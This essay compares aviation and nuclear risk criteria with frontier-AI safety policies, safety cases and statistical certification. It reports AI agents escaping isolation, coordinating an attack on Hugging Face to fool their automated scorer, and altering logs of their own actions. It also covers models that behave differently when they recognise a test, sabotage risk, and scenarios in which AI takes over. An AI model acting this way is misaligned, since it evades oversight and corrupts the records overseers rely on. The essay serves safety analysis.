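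Near misses at reactors also provide evidence about accident risk. The NRC analyses mishaps at American plants and estimates how close each came to damaging the core. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The agency estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's condition would have led to core damage. Such near misses are far more common than core melts and can reveal a fault that a risk model left out, but the estimates of how close they came depend on the same sort of model.

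A third reply is that some countries have standardised their designs. France built most of its reactors in a few series, so experience at one applies to many. But reactors that share a design can also share its faults. In 2022, after finding cracks in emergency cooling pipes, the French operator had about a dozen reactors out of service for inspection or repair.

Aviation provides a partial counterexample. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, replaced mechanical controls with computer signals throughout, a large change for an airliner. Its good long-term record supports Downer's opponents, since it suggests that careful analysis can get a manufacturer safely through such a change. His supporters can point to the three A320s that crashed by January 1992, although investigators attributed those crashes mainly to how the crews flew them.

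The accident record is not enough to determine how much the calculations contributed to safety, because manufacturers combined them with gradual design changes. Engineers who had to show that no single failure would be catastrophic added backups they might otherwise have left out. Downer has a stronger case when he argues that the numbers are least trustworthy for novel designs. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee conceded that risk estimates were inevitably incomplete, but thought staff would make more consistent decisions with them.

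### New rules in the United States

American companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. In some of them the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage," a measure designed for water-cooled reactors, has no obvious meaning. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any technology.

In 2020 the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, a method that the industry had devised. The method plots each group of accidents by frequency and by dose at the site boundary, much as Farmer did in 1967. It then adds up the risk from all the groups and compares the total with the two health objectives, because a line that applies only to single accidents doesn't limit their combined risk. The NRC's staff warned that the line on the graph was not a regulatory limit.

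The NRC commissioners approved the new rule, Part 53, on March 26, 2026 (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). It took effect on April 29, and companies may still use the older rules (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The NRC changed its proposal on the health objectives after public comment (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*).

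The final text contains no number for overall risk. Under the eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, an applicant must analyse the risk to the public using "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. The applicant proposes both the metrics and the objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. The rule has thus made risk assessment central to licensing while leaving the acceptable level of risk to the NRC's judgment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), written to help the parties agree on such metrics, cautioned that meeting them would not on its own show adequate protection.

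On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to decide on construction and operating licences within fixed deadlines, as summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports expanding nuclear power, told reporters that the order did not change the safety threshold itself, according to E&E News' *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*.

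The NRC's main response is a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would define which events a plant must be designed to withstand and which lie beyond its design, and draft guidance gives the thresholds for sorting them. Companies could propose risk-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. Owners could use calculated risk to show that a change to a plant is too small to need the agency's approval. The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

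A precise threshold for ignoring rare events would reduce arguments about the limit, but it would not help much in deciding whether a particular event falls below it. If Japan had told plant owners to ignore any tsunami expected less than once in 10,000 years, TEPCO would still have had to decide whether a 15.7-metre wave was that rare, and its managers distrusted the assessment that pointed to such a wave.

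The NRC can also demand more protection without changing any numerical criterion. After Fukushima, it ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all their normal safety equipment. It treated this as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh the cost.

### Japan's argument over a goal

Japan's regulator aims for core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years and containment failure no more than once in 100,000, according to Gordon and colleagues. To limit land contamination, it also aims for a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance, to happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Fukushima released very roughly 100 times that amount. When Kim and Kim simulated a release at the threshold, they found almost no danger to life and little land contaminated enough to require action, so the limit would cover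 accidents much less severe than Fukushima's.

Japan is still discussing whether to adopt formal safety goals. Zheng and colleagues point out that Japanese utilities already calculate core damage frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and put the risk from earthquakes and tsunamis as low as 1 in 10 billion. A goal of 1 in 10,000 would therefore give them no reason to improve, and might revive the belief that a plant that meets the goal is safe. A goal of 1 in a million could be worse, because utilities would be tempted to adjust their models until their plants passed.

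The proposal keeps the health objectives as an upper limit on risk for every plant. Each utility would also set a target for core damage below its current estimate and commit to physical improvements. Regulators would reset the targets at reviews every ten years. The proposal draws partly on the British "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, under which an owner that has met the numerical targets must still make improvements unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

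A utility could make such a target easier to meet by starting with a high estimate, just as it could pass a fixed goal with a low one. Regulators would need to check the models to prevent either. Zheng and colleagues report that Japan's regulator now mostly offers general comments on the utilities' assessments without independently verifying them, and that the country has few specialists who could verify them.

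## AI developers and regulators borrow the criteria, 2023–2026

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, mostly write their own acceptance criteria and judge for themselves whether they have met them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders check these systems less rigorously than they check consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

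The companies set out their criteria in frontier safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other means. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies were increasingly defining them by abilities.

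### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards under a developer's policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

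OpenAI defines harm about as precisely as the FAA does, but its limit on risk is less precise. The FAA sets a probability for each class of harm, while OpenAI requires safeguards for each level of ability. Suppose a model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If safeguards removed 90 percent of the increase, the model would still add 1 in 10,000 a year. Two reviewers could accept all these figures and disagree about whether the company had sufficiently minimised the risk.

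Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and management made the decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

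Some criteria compare a model with what already exists. OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other conditions, its risk is "net new". It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. Medical device makers make a similar comparison when they show that a product is substantially equivalent to an older one. In both fields, many small changes can add up. If each of ten releases raised the overall risk by 10 percent, and reviewers dismissed each increase as too small to count, the risk would end up about 2.6 times its original level.

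OpenAI also compared a model with its predecessor when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Such a comparison can show that a model has got worse, but not that the earlier model was good enough.

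### "Cannot rule out" and "very low"

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model did. OpenAI took a similar approach on August 7, 2026, when it determined that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability". It paused many workloads until they met a higher security standard, and in September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

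A "cannot rule out" standard favors caution when evidence is lacking, as American drug law does when an applicant has not shown that a drug is safe. How cautious the standard is depends on how much evidence the developer needs to rule something out. If none of 20 novices completes a dangerous task with a model's help, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a company would need about 300 novices to attempt the task without a success.

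Developers also rate risks in words. In a 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work of its own accord, Anthropic called the risk that the model would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader could take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. The FAA attached numbers to "extremely improbable" in 1982 partly to reduce such disagreements. It had failure rates for pumps and wiring to work from, but nobody has a comparable record for sabotage by AI models.

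Outside reviewers can test such a rating only if the company shows them its evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They regard the lowest as the peak of current practice and recommend the second for leading companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

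### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments about an AI system into four kinds:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe
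- controls around it would stop it from causing one
- it can be trusted not to cause one, even though it could
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Developers can test the argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities by looking for those abilities. As models become more capable, this argument fails, and developers have to rely on controls or on evidence about how the model will behave.

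OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments on September 29, 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants developers to:

- check training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating
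- measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that it does not learn to hide its intentions
- try to break out of their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train
- store records of what agents did so that nobody can alter them.

Staff would also write down in advance how the run might go wrong, and record dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

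By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The table shows who makes the main judgments under OpenAI's published rules and proposals.

| Decision | Evidence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Whether safeguards suffice for a model's abilities (2025 framework) | Tests of abilities and reports on safeguards | Safety Advisory Group recommends, management decides |
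| Whether to pause a run after a serious alert (August 2026) | Records of the model's activity | Safety, security and research teams, who should pause unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes |
| Whether to start reinforcement learning (September 2026 proposal) | Alignment tests, containment, monitoring and written dissents | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
| Whether a model moves to the next stage (November 2026) | Tests of the model and its safeguards together | A safety review, which the advisory group may examine and a board committee oversees |

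The alert rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) is the closest to a pass/fail test, because silence or doubt leads to a pause. Other criteria need more interpretation. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", and someone at the company had to decide that the evidence was enough before the run restarted on August 28.

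Most of the people in the table work for the company. Makers of airliners also let their own employees do certification work, but an FAA official can overrule them, and the airplane can't fly passengers without the agency's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority over a government-run AI project. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage. She also concludes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and that pauses are therefore likely. In an early version of its policy, which she cites, Anthropic said that affirmative evidence of safety was "generally not possible today" and implied that it would pause if necessary. The company weakened that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

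Thezvi doubts that completing OpenAI's whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because the company has to enumerate the dangers. This completeness uncertainty is harder to reduce for AI than for a reactor, where analysts can at least work from a complete design. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that a safety case is not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely each one is.

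### The European code

The European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

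For each of these, the company must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of risk. The company must then justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code also asks for risk modelling, but it lets companies express the results in words or numbers.

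The Commission therefore requires AI companies to set a criterion but does not supply one. Under the American rule for new reactors, applicants also propose their own measures and objectives, but the NRC has to accept them before it issues a licence. An AI company sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and does not need approval before release.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. A month earlier, the EU had postponed the separate duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so the wording that management applies when deciding whether a risk is sufficiently minimised also matters in Europe.

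### Proposals for numbers

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers state how much risk is too much. A company might say that its model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. The company would then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit.

Suppose the limit is an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. If 50 people a year attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success, a model reaches the limit when it triples each person's chance. If 500 people attempt one, a 20 percent increase in each person's chance is enough. The capability threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows well, as much as on anything testers can measure.

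The three researchers thought that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to base model release decisions on. They recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. In their view, stating a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that a risk is acceptable. But they also saw that a limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and Japanese researchers fear the same problem with a goal for core damage.

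In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero and two colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Their method starts with a list of the model's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, because a model has no parts like a reactor's pumps and valves whose failures assessors can count. Assessors trace how each item could lead to harm and also work backwards from harms to possible causes. They place the likelihood and severity of each path to harm in broad bands, write down their assumptions and combine the results in a report card. Rogero argues that alignment lacks a precise target, but the method he helped design can still estimate the risk of misalignment.

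Touzet and colleagues say that a model's scores on ability tests are only one input to a risk estimate. For example, whether a model that finds software flaws causes damage also depends on who uses it and against what. They found that all five industries they reviewed, including aviation and nuclear power, combined probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, as the FAA does when it forbids any single failure from destroying an airplane. Because nobody understands current AI models well enough to give such guarantees, they call for research on models whose safety developers can prove.

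On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing that their safeguards suffice before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to define them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

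(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

Anyone can calculate perplexity from a model's predictions, but it measures neither harm nor alignment. Nuclear regulators also use a stand-in, core damage frequency, but they can convert it into a risk of death, whereas nobody can convert perplexity into a chance of catastrophe. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Passing the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and OpenAI did not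 say how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Asking experts about AI risk

AI researchers, like nuclear engineers, have turned to expert judgment because the events that worry them have not happened. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group were all specialists in AI or related fields, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions.

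The concerned group's median estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Discussion barely moved either group. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The two groups were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that within a thousand years AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as extinction or a major fall in population.

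The arithmetic mean of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean is about 1.5 percent. A policy based on either would depend more on which average was chosen than on any shared view. The sceptics' good records on short-range questions are only weak evidence that their forecast for 2100 is accurate.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk produced estimates that a regulator could use more directly. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to about 0.4 percent. Most of the experts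 expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but testing soon suggested that one already had. By their own estimates, that made the risk without the extra safeguards five times as high as they had thought.

In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues tried to link such judgments to tests by having experts estimate probabilities for a cyberattack from a model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Approaches like this could turn a capability score into the input that Touzet and colleagues describe, although experts still have to judge what the exercise results imply about an attack.

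### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems based on their measured failure rates. A regulator would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs that the system must handle. The developer would then have to show that the system stays within the limit, which doesn't require either party to see inside the model.

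The example is a car's automatic braking system, with a limit of one failure per billion hours. Testers take images of pedestrians and randomly disturb each one, for instance with glare or a scratched lens. They record the network's confidence score for its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the testers calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. They average the results over many images and add a margin for sampling error.

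The method can produce tiny probabilities from few tests because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. On that curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, much farther out than any score in an ordinary sample. If one disturbance in 1,000 came from a curve three times as wide as the rest, the true failure probability would be about 2 in 100,000, some 23,000 times the limit. Testers who drew 1,000 disturbances would see about one from the wider curve and could easily conclude that the scores followed a single bell curve.

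Levy and Perl also calculate the margin for sampling error with a rule called Hoeffding's inequality, which works whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep the error below *t* with 99 percent confidence, the rule requires

*n* = ln 100 ÷ (2*t*²)

samples. If *t* is one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion. A computer that tested a million images a second would take some 73,000 years. Counting failures directly, without the bell curve, would take only 4.6 billion samples if none failed. The limit is also per hour while the samples are images, so testers would need to know how many independent chances to fail an hour of driving contains.

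The method has been checked at a much coarser scale. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent. On a language model with typing errors in its input, it estimated 94.44 percent against a true figure of 94.61 percent, even though the scores did not follow a bell curve. This error of 0.17 percentage points is small for that purpose, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

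Even with enough samples, the certificate applies to future operation only if future inputs come from the declared range and in the same proportions as the tests. The formula adds up the failure probability in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs. Suppose a system fails once in a million times in low sun and once in a billion otherwise. If low sun makes up 0.01 percent of its driving, the total is about 1.1 in a billion. In a place where low sun makes up 1 percent, the total for the same system is ten times as high.

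Levy and Perl accept that a material change in conditions cancels the certificate immediately. They suggest that a monitor in the car could detect unfamiliar conditions and stop the car safely, so safety outside the declared range would depend on that monitor. They also treat failures as random and leave out attackers, who would look for the rare disturbance that random sampling missed.

### How AI papers describe the older regimes

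Some of these proposals rest on a simplified account of aviation and nuclear practice. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the NRC "specifies that reactor designs must show" a frequency of large-scale core melts below 1 in 10,000 years, but the legal requirement is adequate protection. The NRC dropped the figure from its safety goals in 1986 and later revived it only as a benchmark.

Levy and Perl argue that regulators can verify such limits for highly complex systems, and they cite the aviation figure as support. In a passage about DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, they write that a critical function must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. But the FAA's numerical method has excluded software errors since 1988, and DO-178 prescribes a development process instead, so nobody measures the software against the limit.

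British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a rounded accident rate and an assumed number of failure conditions, although Levy and Perl describe it as the product of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. The safety record since then is a good reason to keep the limit. But its origin sets a less demanding precedent for AI regulators than Levy and Perl suggest, since a rough number that people could revise was enough to begin with.

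Levy and Perl add, citing a 2011 paper, that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes came after that paper. MCAS pushed the nose down because its requirements had it rely on one sensor, so the statement may still be true if a failure means that a program departed from its requirements. That definition would give little reassurance about an AI system, because its developers have trouble writing down what they require.

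Koessler and colleagues quote the aviation figure accurately but do not say that it applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole airplane. They also write that qualitative risk thresholds "appear to be very uncommon" in regulation, but in American law the binding limits for airliners and reactors are the qualitative phrases "extremely improbable" and "adequate protection".

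## Whether AI alignment differs in degree or in kind

Certifiers and AI developers both have to decide whether a product is safe enough when no test can settle the question. People who think that alignment differs from an airliner or a reactor only in degree build on that similarity. Their argument has five steps:

1. Regulators rounded or negotiated many of their numbers. One in a billion came from an approximate accident rate and an assumption that an airplane has 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
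2. Makers cannot test for some of the required rates before approval. Showing one in a billion would take 3 billion failure-free hours.
3. Experts therefore use judgment to decide which failures to study, which models to trust and when the evidence is enough.
4. The decisions they reach this way have mostly held up.
5. So the fact that people must interpret a standard, and can dispute it, does not by itself rule out assurance that an AI system is aligned.

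The conclusion follows, but it is narrow. It shows that people can apply a standard that isn't precise, but leaves open whether anyone can yet judge alignment well. Examiners can assess a history thesis without an instrument for measuring originality, but that is no reason to trust them to assess a chemistry thesis.

The claim that approval decisions have mostly held up is the easiest to challenge. About a third of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed some new safety action, five reactors melted down in the three best-known nuclear accidents, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. Aviation's overall record is excellent, but if Downer is right, it comes more from service experience and gradual design changes than from judgment at approval. In that case, the record is evidence for expert judgment combined with decades of correction,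 and AI developers would need both.

AI experts also disagree more persistently than most of the experts certifiers rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups differed by a factor of about 170 on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and discussion barely narrowed the gap. By contrast, researchers could correct for most of the difference between the two earthquake studies of the 1980s.

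Yudkowsky (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) He argues that NASA's process works on designs that should succeed according to well-understood physics, and that it guards against surprises. If the same engineers were asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, they would mostly learn from the process that they did not have a safe one and should not release it. He thinks scientists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what happens inside a language model. This objection is compatible with the five steps, because a certifier who refuses approval has also applied the standard. But it suggests that experts could be good at recognising an unsafe AI system long before they can recognise a safe one.

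Those who see a difference in kind point to four features of the older regimes that they think alignment lacks:

- People can recognise the harm when it happens, even if nobody knows how probable it is.
- A part does not behave differently because somebody is testing it.
- Engineers can list most of the ways in which a product can fail.
- Regulators can correct errors that appear in service.

### Recognising the harm

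An airliner crash is obvious, but an AI system might mislead its users for months before anyone noticed, and people might then disagree about whether it had done any harm.

Everyone would, however, recognise the worst outcomes as harms. In 2022 Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some enormously valuable task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He set the bar for alignment that low because he thought current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Like the aircraft rule, his bar combines a clear harm with a probability that somebody has to estimate.

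The older regimes also deal with harms that nobody can see directly. A reactor that barely met the NRC's cancer objective would cause too few deaths to detect by counting, and a drug's side effects can look like the disease it treats. The premise is therefore too simple about both AI alignment and the older regimes.

AI alignment still differs in its warning signs. A failed backup pump harms nobody, and a mechanic can find it before the main pump fails. The equivalent in an AI system would be an unintended goal that has not yet affected its behavior. Developers have no inspection that reliably finds such a goal, so they depend heavily on how the system behaves in tests.

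### Systems that recognise a test

Engineers can assume that a valve works the same way whether or not they are testing it, but language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, though with different records and questions.

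These scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, but it may not consider the possibility unprompted. Some of the clues may also be superficial. In one experiment, about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed came from which model had written the replies.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal that separated test questions from ordinary conversations in all six open models it studied. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The signal may partly reflect subject matter, since test questions don't look much like ordinary chat. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it has not recognised one.

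Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) lists studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that altering the internal signal of test recognition made models more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

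Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to assess whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

If a model behaves well in all 300 tests, evaluators can usually conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves less than about 1 time in 100. But if the model recognises nine in ten of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 tests are informative. Those 30 support a limit of about 1 in 10, and the evaluators would not know which ones they are. If the model recognised every test, running more would not help. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would with real people.

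### The agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills that OpenAI was running on its own agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported several findings that bear on testing:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
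- They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test.
- The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned task.
- Agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained altered entries, all on a small scale.

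Some of these agents edited the logs of their own tests, which a pump cannot do, so an evaluator can no longer assume that a test record is accurate.

The findings are weaker evidence that AI agents will deceive people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering records always concerned the automated scorer and never human readers. But Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that people might review the same records. METR also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and could not rule out that it had missed larger alterations.

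Certifiers have dealt with test subjects that behave differently under observation, though these were usually people. Test pilots know that a failure is coming, and patients who guess that they are taking a real drug may report feeling better. Manufacturers can also design products to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

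When a system may behave differently under test, researchers and regulators either disguise the test or check behaviour in ordinary use. AI developers are trying both. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 making tests out of real conversations, with the new model writing only the last reply. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. Checking ordinary use can catch cheating that shows up there, as Volkswagen's did, but it would not expose an AI system that behaved well until a rare opportunity arose. Pilots, patients and dishonest manufacturers also react to testing, but certifiers have never had to approve a component that might conceal its own faults.

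### Listing the ways to fail

Engineers begin a functional hazard assessment by identifying the functions an airplane must perform. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of functions, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after training it. Cotra began the investigation thinking that a few agents might have broken out separately, and that they wanted to steal answers. She was wrong about the scale, the cooperation and the motive.

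But the older lists also had serious gaps. Fukushima's risk assessment left out flooding, and Boeing put MCAS in the wrong hazard class. An AI list can be fairly short if it lists outcomes. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four ways AI systems could come to have the power to kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to go wrong | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
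|---|---|---|
| One agent, acting alone | That agent tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Several agents, acting together | All of them try, and they can coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Many agents, acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at around the same time | Harder still, because stopping agents from coordinating would not prevent it |
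| Many agents, acting separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power, one after another | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each case |

Like a hazard assessment, the table starts from an outcome and leaves the detailed causes for later. It also depends on failures being independent, as the calculation for two hydraulic systems did. If four agents each had a 1 in 100 chance of seeking power and decided independently, the chance that all four would do so would be about 1 in 100 million. If they were copies of one model with the same flaw, it could be close to 1 in 100. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the main message board quickly joined the attack, according to METR. Developers therefore have good reason not to count copies of a model as separate safeguards.

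Listing the possible failures of a general AI model is harder than listing those of an airplane. This looks like a difference of degree, because certifiers face the same difficulty whenever a system is new or complex.

### Learning before the first critical try

Boeing had to fix MCAS before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again. The strongest argument that AI alignment differs in kind is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might leave nobody able to correct it.

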